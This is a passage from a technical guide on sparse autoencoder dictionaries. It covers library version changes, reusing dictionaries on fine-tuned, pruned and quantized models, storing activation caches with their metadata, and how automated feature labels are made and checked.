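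| b_dec always starts at zero | No error if the script relied on the default, but training gives a different dictionary |
| The L1 sparsity penalty always takes decoder length into account | No error if the script relied on the default, but training gives a different dictionary |

The bandwidth controls how close a value must be to a threshold to affect that threshold during training. An old training script will most likely stop at the first missing option. Once the user repairs the script, it runs with the new defaults, and the silent changes take effect. These changes affect only new dictionaries, so they matter to someone reproducing an old dictionary but not to someone loading it.

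Version 6.12.3, released on September 26, 2025, fixed a separate fault in how the library converts its own older TopK dictionaries when loading them. The release notes don't describe the fault, its effect or the first version that had it. It may have come from a change in where K is stored. Older files kept K among the activation function's general arguments, while version 6 has a separate setting for it.

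If the converter ignored TopK and used ReLU, it would have kept every positive value, and L0 could have been in the thousands for a dictionary with K = 64. If it used the wrong K, the output would have looked much more normal. The converter may also have stopped with an error. Anyone who used an old TopK dictionary with version 6 before that date can load it again in a newer version and compare the strengths.

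By contrast, the change in return values has attracted outdated instructions but does little damage. Hugging Face automatically generates a short code example for SAELens repositories, and it still unpacks three values:

`sae, cfg_dict, sparsity = SAE.from_pretrained(...)`

The same line was correct when chanind used it in *SAEs for use with the SAELens library* in January 2025. McDougall and colleagues also use it in their example for Gemma Scope 2, which came out five months after version 6. On dams2005's page, the generated example unpacks three values, but the author's code further down expects one.

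Both forms load the same weights in version 6, so a reader who copies the old form gets a warning, but the results are still correct. The opposite mismatch is also easy to notice, because in an older version of the library the new form assigns all three values to `sae`, and the program stops when the user calls `sae.encode`.

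## Using a dictionary on a fine-tuned or compressed model

Training dictionaries takes a lot of computation. Gemma Scope used more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, according to Lieberum and colleagues. Researchers therefore often take a dictionary made for one model and apply it to a related model. They know that the dictionary and the new model don't match, but hope that the mismatch is small enough to ignore.

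A dictionary trained on one model is sometimes applied to a related model, usually a fine-tuned or compressed version of the original. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller set of texts, for example to turn a base (pretrained) model into a chat model. Two common kinds of compression are pruning, which sets some weights to zero, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. None of these methods changes the shape of the activations, so the old dictionary still loads.

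The activations themselves can change in several ways:

- Their norm can grow, which can switch on features that should be silent, as a wrong scaling factor can.
- Their direction can change, which makes some features stronger and others weaker.
- The model can learn to represent something new. The dictionary has no feature for it, so it ends up in the reconstruction error or spread over unrelated features.

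A dictionary can reconstruct activations well even when its features have changed meaning. Suppose a base model uses one direction for legal disclaimers, and the chat model comes to use it for refusing requests. The dictionary can still reconstruct the chat model's activations perfectly, but the old label will mislead anyone who relies on it. Automated interpretability scores are not enough to rule this out either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries with key parts frozen at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

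### Reconstruction in chat models

In 2024, researchers tested whether dictionaries transfer between the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. They trained a dictionary on each version, at the same middle layer and on text from the Pile, and then swapped them. In Mistral's chat model, the two dictionaries gave nearly the same spliced loss, although the base dictionary had a higher L0. The swap failed for Google's first Gemma 2B, whose chat weights are unusually far from its base weights.

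These results exclude the activations with the largest norms, which neither dictionary could reconstruct in the other model. These were less than 1% of activations and mostly came from special tokens such as BOS. The main tests also used ordinary text without chat markers. On a small set of chat prompts and answers, both dictionaries did worse than on the Pile, but the base dictionary still did about as well as the chat dictionary.

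Lieberum and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Gemma 2 9B. They had the chat model write 1,024 answers, then spliced in dictionaries trained on either the base or the chat model. The base dictionaries increased the loss only slightly more than the chat dictionaries, but compared less favorably on FVU. The team speculated that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, spliced loss is a poor test of whether a dictionary is suitable for studying a chat model's new behavior.

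The chat dictionaries were also a fairly lenient standard, because they were not trained on real conversations either. Their training text was the usual pretraining documents with chat markers added.

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested a Gemma Scope dictionary on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using 409,000 tokens of web text. Replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. They concluded that the dictionary transfers, but it works about equally badly in both models. The typical probability of the correct token falls to 42% of its normal value in the base model and 41% in the chat model. Part of the damage may come from the BOS token, which Gemma Scope's training data left out, if the test replaced that token's activation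 too.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used a more careful design in *Feature Drift* to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the text. They trained TopK dictionaries on the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Switching from web text to chat conversations, with the base model unchanged, raised FVU by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added only another 2–3%. Someone who used a dictionary with the model it was trained on, but on a different kind of text, would therefore see most of the same increase. The increase was very small for the Qwen models, which they attributed to conversations in the base models' training data.

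Transfer can also depend on depth. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In the chat version, base and chat dictionaries had nearly the same effect on the loss at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23. At layer 27, the deepest, the base dictionary increased the loss much more. The Gemma, Llama and Qwen tests above used no layer deeper than about three-quarters of the way through the network, so they don't rule out a similar failure near the output.

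The transfer tests in *DLM-Scope* measured reconstruction and loss. They did not measure whether individual features responded to the same things, although the abstract describes the features as "stable" during later training.

### Too many active features in Gemma 2 9B

The first sign of a mismatch that users notice is often a higher L0. In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, ShayanShamsi asked Google about a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 20 of the base Gemma 2 9B. The folder name listed an average L0 of 68. ShayanShamsi ran the dictionary on the chat model with an 83-token prompt and counted the features with a strength above 1. The first token had 5,245, almost a third of the dictionary. The other 82 had between 56 and 155, with an average of 105.

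Google replied that this was expected because chat models generally have larger activations, so more features fire. This is plausible for the 82 ordinary tokens, but nobody in the thread tested it. The 68 is an average over a large amount of pretraining text, and a single prompt can differ from that average even in the base model. Running the base model on the same prompt would show how much of the increase comes from the text. Dividing the chat model's activations by the ratio of its activation norm to the base model's would then test Google's explanation. If larger activations are the whole cause, the number of active features should fall to the base model's level.

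The explanation fits the first token less well. That position normally holds BOS, and the dictionary wasn't trained on its very large activation. The base model would probably also have thousands of active features there. Including this token raises the prompt's average from 105 to 167.

### Whether features keep their meaning

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared individual feature strengths before and after fine-tuning. Chopra started from the chat version of Gemma 3 1B and trained separate copies on different tasks. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope 2 and stayed fixed. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models after 2,000 training examples, for the raw activations and for the lists of feature strengths from the dictionary with 262,000 features:

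| Task | Raw, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Math problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Raw cosine similarity can be high because all activations share a large common part. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99. If a dictionary first subtracts the average, say (10, 0, 0), the remaining vectors are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0 and can activate different features. A raw similarity of 0.96 is therefore weak evidence that the old dictionary still gives the same readings.

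But a feature can change in strength and keep its meaning. A feature for contradictions should probably become more active when a model learns to look for contradictions. Chopra's similarity scores can't distinguish this case from one where the model now uses the direction for something else.

Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on identical text and selected the tokens whose activations had changed most (a cosine similarity below 0.9), which were about 13–17% of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, each version had 100 active features, and the two shared only about 18 to 67 of them (a Jaccard similarity of 0.1 to 0.5). The team scaled each model's activations separately, so larger norms in the chat model can't explain the difference.

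The dictionaries still reconstructed the changed activations fairly well. Their squared error was 30–70% of the squared distance between the base and chat activations, so they captured part of what was new in the chat model. Some of the turnover may come from TopK, because a tiny change can swap the feature ranked 100th for the one ranked 101st. Adding random noise as large as the base-chat difference to the base activations would show how much turnover occurs without fine-tuning.

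The same team tested whether the changed features affect behavior. For both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they listed the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined the features on each list to approximate the chat model's known refusal direction. When they removed the direction built from the chat list, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. When they removed the one built from the base list, it fell only to about 70%.

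This is good evidence that a feature's role can change. Someone who chose refusal features by running the base model would have missed nearly all the ones that mattered in the chat model. However, the chat model received its usual markers, while the base model received the request and a newline, so some of the difference between the lists may come from the prompt format.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports more encouraging results from applying Gemma Scope features chosen on the base model to the chat model. A feature that detects incorrect code had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.821 in the base model and 0.772 in the chat model. Strengthening another feature corrected 4.04% of wrong answers in the base model and 2.93% in the chat model, and both effects were statistically significant.

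The F1 scores may be less impressive than they look. The base model failed 70.1% of the programming tasks and the chat model failed 61.6%. If the test sets had the same proportions, a detector that labeled every answer incorrect would score 0.824 and 0.762, almost the same as the feature's scores. The steering result is better evidence because it shows the direction still had some of its old effect.

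Other work assumes that features keep their meanings. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) follows features of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through fine-tuning on math, on the grounds that a feature "usually continues to represent similar concepts". It cites the Gemma Scope paper by Lieberum and colleagues for this, but they measured loss and FVU and only speculated about the features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* found that deleting the features that had changed most hurt the model's math much more than deleting random ones. This suggests that those features matter for math, but they may no longer represent the same concepts.

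### Pruned models

Pruning methods differ in which weights they remove. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. Suppose one weight is 0.1 with inputs around 50, and another is 0.5 with inputs around 2. Magnitude pruning would remove the first, while Wanda would remove the second, because its product is about 1 and the first weight's is about 5.

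Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, ran Google's dictionaries on pruned Gemma models. The table combines their reconstruction results with the models' perplexity on a standard text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Pruning | FVU | L0 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| | Wanda, 30% | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
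| | Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| | Magnitude, 30% | 0.024 | 10.0 | 333 |
| | Magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 | Over 1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| | Wanda, 30% | 0.283 | 93.1 | 489 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |
| | Magnitude, 30% | 0.369 | 52.9 | 2,359 |
| | Magnitude, 50% | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing dictionaries remain usable on models pruned with Wanda, at least up to 50% pruning. Gemma 3's perplexity makes this conclusion hard to accept. At 50%, the dictionary still reconstructs the activations almost perfectly, but the model has lost nearly all its ability to predict text. Dictionaries that the team trained themselves also reconstructed a broken Gemma 3 better than the working one. Their FVU fell from 0.367 on the unpruned model to 0.241 after 60% Wanda pruning, when perplexity was over 110,000.

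Google's Gemma 3 dictionary may have a very low FVU because a few huge values make up nearly all the variance in the raw activations, as Delisle and Tan found in other models. The dictionary left 1.1% of the variance unexplained with about 11 active features, while the team's own dictionaries left 36.7% with 64. The team scaled every entry of the activation to the same variance before training its own dictionaries, so no entry could dominate their score. Gemma 3 seems to have such huge values, since two runs at a deeper layer failed when numbers exceeded the 16-bit limit of about 65,500. If this is the cause, we can learn little about most of the features from the rise in FVU from 0.011 to 0.024. The fall in L0 from 11.4 to 4.5 under magnitude pruning is a clearer warning.

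Gemma 2's baseline of 0.267 is much higher. It's hard to check against Google's results because Lieberum and colleagues published curves rather than a number for each dictionary. The team's own dictionaries had an FVU of 0.409 on the same unpruned model, so 0.267 isn't obviously wrong. The perplexity of 410 is more suspicious. Borobia and colleagues call it anomalously high and suspect that their short contexts of 256 tokens caused it. A missing BOS token is another possible cause, and it would also have changed the activations that the dictionary received.

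The best case for reuse is Gemma 2 with 30% Wanda pruning. Perplexity rose by 19%, FVU by 0.016 and L0 by 4%, although the doubts about the baseline apply here too.

Borobia and colleagues also trained new dictionaries on the pruned models and looked for matching decoder directions. In Gemma 2 at 30% pruning, 79.4% of the features had a match after Wanda and 21.3% after magnitude pruning. Two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds shared less than 4% of their features. The team took this gap as proof that the comparison measured real effects of pruning. But the pruning comparison used dictionaries with the same seed, and some of the matches may exist because those dictionaries presumably started from the same random weights.

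A shared start could also help explain the paper's main finding, that rarely active features survive pruning best. In Gemma 3 at 30% magnitude pruning, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. Rare features receive fewer updates in training, so they may stay closer to their starting directions. Repeating the comparison with different seeds would test this.

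### Quantized models

Round-to-nearest quantization, the simplest method, replaces each weight with the closest value on an evenly spaced scale. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, a 4-bit scale has steps of 0.1, so 0.26 becomes 0.3. An 8-bit scale has steps of about 0.0055.

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran the original and quantized models on the same tokens and encoded both models' activations with the same dictionary. For each reasonably active feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its strengths in the two models and counted the feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9.

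| Bits | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Perplexity change | Features surviving, Gemma 2 2B | Perplexity change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

This correlation is a better test of meaning than FVU, because a label describes which tokens a feature responds to, and the correlation measures whether it still responds to the same ones. But correlation ignores overall size, so a feature that became half as strong on every token would still have a correlation of 1, even though it might fall below a threshold that a user had set.

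At 8 bits, nearly all the features passed the test. Lieberum and colleagues likewise found that running Gemma Scope and its model in 16-bit precision instead of 32-bit had almost no effect on loss. At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved, but almost a fifth of its features failed the test. Most of the damage at 6 bits was mild. About half of Gemma's features fell below 0.9, but none fell below 0.5.

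Features with high peak strengths are more likely to survive compression. In the 6-bit Gemma, 92% of the quarter with the highest peaks survived, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest. A user can therefore estimate a feature's risk from the original model alone. The 4-bit results are probably worse than users would see in practice, because popular methods such as GPTQ and AWQ choose the rounded values more carefully.

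Slightly blurred features might still cause problems in combination. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small, heavily quantized models often still use rare words that they can no longer define. The paper suggests that one blurred feature may be enough to retrieve a word, while a definition needs many features at once. This is a hypothesis, and the study leaves testing it on the models' internal activations to future work.

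### Reuse or retraining

Reusing a dictionary takes less compute than training a new one, and it gives researchers a fixed reference. If they train a new dictionary for the chat model, its features will differ from the old ones partly because of fine-tuning and partly because dictionaries vary from one training run to the next. If they use the old dictionary on both models, any difference in feature strengths must come from the activations.

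A new dictionary isn't always better, either. Gupte and colleagues tested dictionaries for the layer 12 attention outputs of a Gemma 2 2B model with half its weights removed by Wanda. On a measure of how well the model's predictions are preserved, where 1 is perfect, the original dictionary scored 0.852 and one trained on the pruned model scored 0.824. This shows that retraining can waste effort. It doesn't show that the pruned model suits the old dictionary better, because the two dictionaries were probably trained on different text.

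The main argument for retraining a dictionary is that the old one can't have a feature for something the original model didn't represent. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the dictionaries in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* directly on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. They used some of the resulting features to steer the models toward refusal, a behavior that base models largely lack.

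Continuing to train an existing dictionary takes less compute than training a new one. In the 2024 tests on Mistral, researchers trained the base dictionary further on 5 million activations from the chat model. The result was about as good as a chat dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million, and it could handle the very large activations that had caused trouble before. The researchers did not check whether its features were equally interpretable. Another option is a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary for both models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses crosscoders to track how concepts shift or emerge during fine-tuning.

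Whether to reuse an old dictionary or train a new one depends on the claim. For a first look at the middle layers of a chat model, or of a model quantized to 8 bits, an old dictionary is probably good enough. If a claim depends on what one feature means, the researcher should run that feature on the changed model and read the texts that activate it, which takes far less work than retraining the dictionary. Reuse is riskiest for a negative claim, such as the claim that a chat model has no internal sign of deception. If fine-tuning created that sign, the old dictionary may have no feature for it.

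## Stored activations

Training a dictionary requires running the subject model on a lot of text to produce activations. Researchers often train many dictionaries on the same activations, with different widths or sparsity levels, so they save the activations in a cache once and read them back for each run. The choices of tokens, weights, code and hook point can't be changed in a saved cache. People who use the cache may never load the model, so they have little chance of noticing a mistake in those choices.

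### Size and cost

The size of an uncompressed cache is

tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

Storing one layer's activations for 1.2 million images takes 723 GB in an example from the documentation for saev, the library for vision models. The model splits each image into 196 patches and adds one summary vector, which gives 197 vectors per image, or about 240 million in total. Each vector has 768 numbers of 4 bytes. Multiplying the documentation's figures gives about 726 GB, slightly more than the total it states.

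Text caches can be much larger. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 TiB to store 8 billion activations from one place in Gemma 2 9B, and about 17 PiB for all the places in the 2B and 9B models. They still estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They would generate activations during training if disk space were short, the disks were too slow (one dictionary for the 9B model needs more than 1 GiB per second), or they knew all the training settings in advance.

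Llama Scope generated activations during training, which made it possible to train a dictionary for an 8B model on a single GPU. But with this approach, training dictionaries of several widths at the same place in the model means computing the same activations several times.

A smaller cache can also be enough. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) finds that new activations stop improving the dictionary after a certain number of distinct ones. If that number is 100 million and the run needs 800 million in total, a researcher can store 100 million and read them eight times. The paper reports that at least this eightfold saving was possible in every setting it tested.

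### What a cache can lose

An older release of SAELens shows how little a cache file may contain. The code ran the model on a batch of texts, put all the activations in one list, shuffled the list and saved it under the single name "activations". The file recorded the vectors and their number format, but it left out:

- Token IDs and positions. Without them, users can't tell which word produced a vector, so they can't label features. They can exclude BOS activations only by guessing from the norms.
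- Document boundaries. Without them, users can't keep whole documents aside for testing. Tokens from one document end up in both the training and test data, which can make the test score look too good.
- The shuffling order. Only someone who saved the state of the random number generator can undo the shuffle.
- The hook point, model revision and library version. The array shape reveals only the width.

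A user can still train a dictionary on such a file and compute its L0 and FVU, since none of this depends on the order of the vectors. But computing spliced loss requires running the model on the text.

Before training, a function called `check_cached_activations_against_config` checked the cache. Despite its name, it only checked that the directory existed and held enough activations. A cache from another model of the same width would have passed.

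The loading code in that release also seems to have skipped the fixed scaling factor, because it returned cached activations before reaching the line that applies the factor. A user who asked for scaling would have trained on unscaled activations unless the cached ones were already scaled.

### One position off

A cache that includes token IDs can still pair them with the wrong activations. Suppose the model reads BOS, `The`, ` cat`, ` sat` and ` down`. One script drops the BOS activation, and another shortens the token list to match by cutting off the last token instead of the first:

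| Row | Activation computed at | Token stored beside it | Strength of a feature for cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `The` | BOS | 0 |
| 1 | ` cat` | `The` | 8 |
| 2 | ` sat` | ` cat` | 0 |
| 3 | ` down` | ` sat` | 0 |

Both lists have four entries, so no shape check fails. The feature for cats now appears to respond to "The" before an animal, which is believable because language models predict the next word. L0 and FVU stay the same because the vectors haven't changed.

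Comparing two versions of an activation cache token by token immediately reveals whether one is shifted. In *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026), a cache had a correlation of exactly 1 with itself, but only 0.15 to 0.38 with a copy shifted by one token. Yeung repeated the check after every code change.

Padding can cause larger errors. If a program pads a three-token sentence to eight positions by adding padding after it, the last real token is at index 2. With Gemma's left padding, the last token is at index 7 and index 2 holds padding. Gemma's activations depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at index 2 contains no information about the sentence.

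*A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (Balogh, 2026) describes this error in caches for Gemma 2. The study measured how much a dictionary's features change when a sentence changes slightly, for example from "3 doses" to "8 doses". Some changes had much more effect than others, and training was supposed to reduce this imbalance. With a fixed index, Gemma's imbalance appeared to level off. This could have been mistaken for a property of the model, but Balogh attributes it to the wrong token position. The final analyses use the attention mask, which marks the real tokens, to find the last one in each sentence.

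Storing the context beside each value makes such errors easier to find. Each row of *pythia 12b neuron dataset examples*, a Hugging Face dataset, lists the layer, neuron, activation, position, text and 16 token IDs. The first two rows are for the same neuron in the first layer. The text in one row is "Tri", with the activation at position 0, and the text in the other is "the Arc de Tri", with the activation at position 3. Both positions have the token ID 11,835, and both activations are 2.478516. The activations should match because Pythia's first MLP reads the token's vector before attention has added anything from the context. A shift of one position would pair the same value with two different tokens.

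### Precision and compression

A file's number format doesn't always match the precision the model ran in. The Pythia dataset stores activations as 32-bit numbers, but one value, 2.478516, equals 1,269/512 to the digits shown, and fp16, a common 16-bit format, has steps of exactly 1/512 near that value. The model probably ran in 16-bit precision, and its activations were converted to 32-bit afterwards.

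Whether this matters depends on how the activations are used. Yeung changed a cache of 20 million GPT-2 Small activations in several ways, then ran two tests. The first applied an existing dictionary to the original and changed caches and correlated the feature strengths. The second trained a new dictionary on the changed cache and counted how many of the original features had a match with a correlation above 0.9.

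| Change | Correlation, existing dictionary | Features matched after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| One number in a million changed by the smallest possible step | 1.00000 | 70.5% |
| Numbers stored as fp16 | 0.99997 | 60.6% |
| Model run in bf16, another 16-bit format | 0.99819 | 51.2% |
| 4-bit storage, each entry standardized first | 0.98466 | 38.0% |
| 4-bit storage, one scale per token | 0.84005 | 15.6% |
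| Same cache, different training seed | — | 23.0% |

16-bit storage is precise enough for running an existing dictionary, but training can turn a tiny difference in the data into a different set of features. Regenerating a cache with another library version or on other hardware will probably change the numbers slightly, so a retrained dictionary is likely to differ from the original even if every setting is right.

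These percentages apply to fairly short training runs, and many of the unmatched features had only shifted. In the test that changed one number in a million, lowering the threshold to 0.7 raised the share of features matched from 70.5% to 89.8%. The difference doesn't show up in reconstruction scores, since FVU stayed between 0.1355 and 0.1361 for fp16 and the better 4-bit formats.

Simple 4-bit storage is inaccurate because a few entries of each activation are much larger than the rest. If the largest entry is 3,000 and the scale has seven steps on each side of zero, each step is about 430, and every entry between about -215 and 215 rounds to zero. Standardizing each entry across the dataset first avoids this, but the user then needs the means and standard deviations to recover the activations.

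Other compressed caches also need extra files or fields. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) used 8-bit storage and further compression to reduce a cache for Llama 3.2 1B from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. It stores a scale factor for each layer with each chunk of data, and losing those factors would put every layer on the wrong scale. The paper reports that 8-bit storage introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5%, so the compressed cache can't replace the original in every experiment.

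*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a cache that stores activations for only some tokens and compresses each one to 1,024 numbers with a fixed matrix. The cache also saves the token positions and the matrix for reuse. Without the positions, the file would still load, but nobody could tell which part of the input each vector corresponded to.

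### OpenAI's GPT-2 neurons

In May 2023, OpenAI published one of the first large collections of activations and explanations, covering all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to write the explanations. Each neuron has a file of short, tokenized texts with its activation on every token. The texts include those with the strongest activations and random samples.

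The team later disclosed that it had run the GPT-2 models with the wrong version of GELU, the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation. SourcePulse's *automated-interpretability*, a summary of OpenAI's repository, says this led to "minor discrepancies" from the original model's activations.

How minor depends partly on which version the team used. GELU multiplies an input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GPT-2 uses an approximation based on the tanh function, but other programs use the exact formula or a faster approximation, z × sigmoid(1.702z). For an input of 2, the results are:

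| Version | Activation | Difference from GPT-2's version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's tanh approximation | 1.9546 | — |
| Exact GELU | 1.9545 | 0.0001 |
| Sigmoid approximation | 1.9357 | 0.0189 |

These are the differences at a single neuron. The MLP's output also changes, so later layers receive slightly different inputs and the errors can build up.

A small error in stored activations probably leaves most of a neuron's top-activating texts the same. It causes more trouble for someone who recomputes the activations with correct code and gets slightly different values, because they can't easily tell whether they have the wrong neuron, the wrong tokens or a slightly different model. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reused OpenAI's stored activations, so any error in them carried over into its analysis.

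Regenerating the data was also difficult. At least one user complained that the released code pointed to files on a Microsoft Azure server and offered no way to run a model and record its activations, and that the demonstration notebooks didn't work. Another person modified the code to load the files without an Azure account.

The files include the tokens, so an outsider can check for the GELU error by running them through an independent copy of GPT-2 and comparing the activations with the stored ones. A list of the model, tokens and hook points would not have revealed the error, because all of them could be correct. Rerunning OpenAI's own inference code would only have reproduced the same wrong values.

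### Metadata in current tools

Tools differ in how much of this information they keep. The table compares the older SAELens format with saev and the Pythia dataset:

| Information | SAELens, older release | saev | *pythia 12b neuron dataset examples* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Not in the file | Model family and checkpoint name | In the dataset's name |
| Place in the model | Not in the file | Layer numbers | Layer and neuron numbers |
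| Source of each value | Lost in shuffling | Order of the vectors in the file | Text, token IDs and position |
| Input data | Not in the file | Dataset settings, number of images and seed | Short texts in each row |
| Library version | Not in the file | Not listed | Not listed |

saev writes its settings to a file called `metadata.json`, and later steps read it. This is necessary because the activations are in raw binary files. Four vectors of width 768 contain as many numbers as three of width 1,024, so a program with the wrong width could read the file without an error and split every vector in the wrong place.

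saev also names each cache directory after a hash of its settings, which helps users avoid mixing up caches. But the hash doesn't cover the activations themselves. If the publisher of the vision model replaced its weights under the same name, a new cache would get the same hash.

Some tools don't save activations. Draye and colleagues note that an EleutherAI library for training cross-layer transcoders computes them during training. To inspect those activations, an outsider needs the model, text and code to produce them again.

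### Publishing the activations or the code

Researchers can publish the activations, a script that regenerates them, or both. Each option allows different checks:

| Published | What an outsider can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled activations | The dictionary's L0 and FVU, and whether training on the same data gives the same dictionary | Whether the activations came from the stated model and text |
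| Ordered activations with token IDs and document boundaries | Also whether rerunning the model on a sample gives the same values | What the original code did, if the values differ |
| Script, text and exact model revision | The code, and whether it gives similar activations today | Whether the original activations were the same |

A script that regenerates activations takes almost no space, but running it can require a lot of compute, and it stops being useful if the source text becomes unavailable or a library changes. A cache preserves the exact activations, including any mistakes. Publishing a script with a small sample of the original activations lets outsiders test the script with little compute. Activations from one layer of GPT-2 Small for 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens take about 393 MB at 32-bit precision.

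*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), a study of models that control robots, promises to release its code and activations. Neuronpedia is developing export tools that will let users share activations with explanations and metadata.

Sometimes researchers can't share everything needed to regenerate a cache. *Glyph* (2026) applies dictionaries to medical scans. Its code and dictionaries are available, and people who sign a data-use agreement can download one of its scan collections. That collection omits the study's laboratory results and long-term patient records, and the researchers don't distribute their patient-level data from the Mayo Clinic. Outsiders can therefore recompute activations for the scans they can obtain, but they have to trust the reported results for the Mayo Clinic patients.

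## Feature labels and the evidence behind them

Most people who use a dictionary read a feature's label before they look at its activations. The label is text stored next to an index, so a wrong label never causes a software error. A language model usually wrote it after reading a few short passages, and often nobody has tested it.

### How a label is made

The usual method comes from OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2's neurons and has three steps:

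1. Collect passages in which the feature is active, as for a dashboard.
2. Show them to an explainer, a language model that writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. Score the description by checking how well another model can use it to predict where the feature is active. Many labels never get this far.

Projects make different choices at each step. The table compares *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) and the labeling tests by Delisle and Tan.

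| | *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* | *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* | Delisle and Tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample text | First 50,000 lines of OpenWebText | 10 million tokens of the Pile or FineWeb | About 500,000 tokens for explaining, and as many again for scoring |
| Passage length | 64 tokens | 32 tokens | One token and up to 32 before it |
| Passages shown | 5 of the 20 strongest | 40, from weak to strong | Up to 30: the 10 strongest and 20 from weak to strong |
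| Explainer | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B, each testing the other's labels |

An explainer model can only describe what the sample text contains. Neuronpedia's dashboard for feature 255 of a GPT-2 Small dictionary covers 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each from OpenWebText, or about 3.1 million tokens. The feature is active on 0.130% of them, or about 4,100 tokens. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled it "references to software updates and version numbers". If the feature also responds to something that is rare on OpenWebText's web pages or takes more than 128 tokens to recognize, the label can't include it.

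Some features don't activate in a given sample. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) looked for 300 features of a Pythia-160M dictionary in samples from several text collections. They found activations for 258 features in the Pile but only 215 in Wikipedia.

Including or omitting the BOS token can also affect feature labels. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recomputed the activations for passages that Neuronpedia stores for a GPT-2 Small dictionary. The median correlation with the stored values was 0.978 with BOS but 0.082 without it, because the first word of each passage then typically accounted for 84% of the total feature strength. A dashboard made without BOS would mostly show the first words of passages, and the explainer would base the feature's label on them.

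Showing the explainer only the passages that activate a feature most strongly can make the label too narrow, because the feature may respond weakly to a much wider range of text. Cutting passages short can remove the context that caused the feature to activate, even when the token it activated on is still shown.

### Different explainers, different labels

Many Neuronpedia labels carry the method name `oai_token-act-pair`. Neuronpedia describes this as OpenAI's method, which Johnny Lin modified to support more models, and says it uses the "default prompts from the main branch" of the code. A main branch can change, so the method name doesn't identify the exact wording of the prompt.

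The same description page lists recent labels, including several for a single feature. For feature 3553 of a Gemma 2B dictionary, GPT-4o mini wrote "statements or discussions related to economic agreements or negotiations", while GPT-4o wrote "names of places or locations". GPT-4 Turbo's label also described place names, along with other proper nouns. The labels agreed much more closely for two other features of that dictionary, one for small and medium-sized businesses and one for credit ratings.

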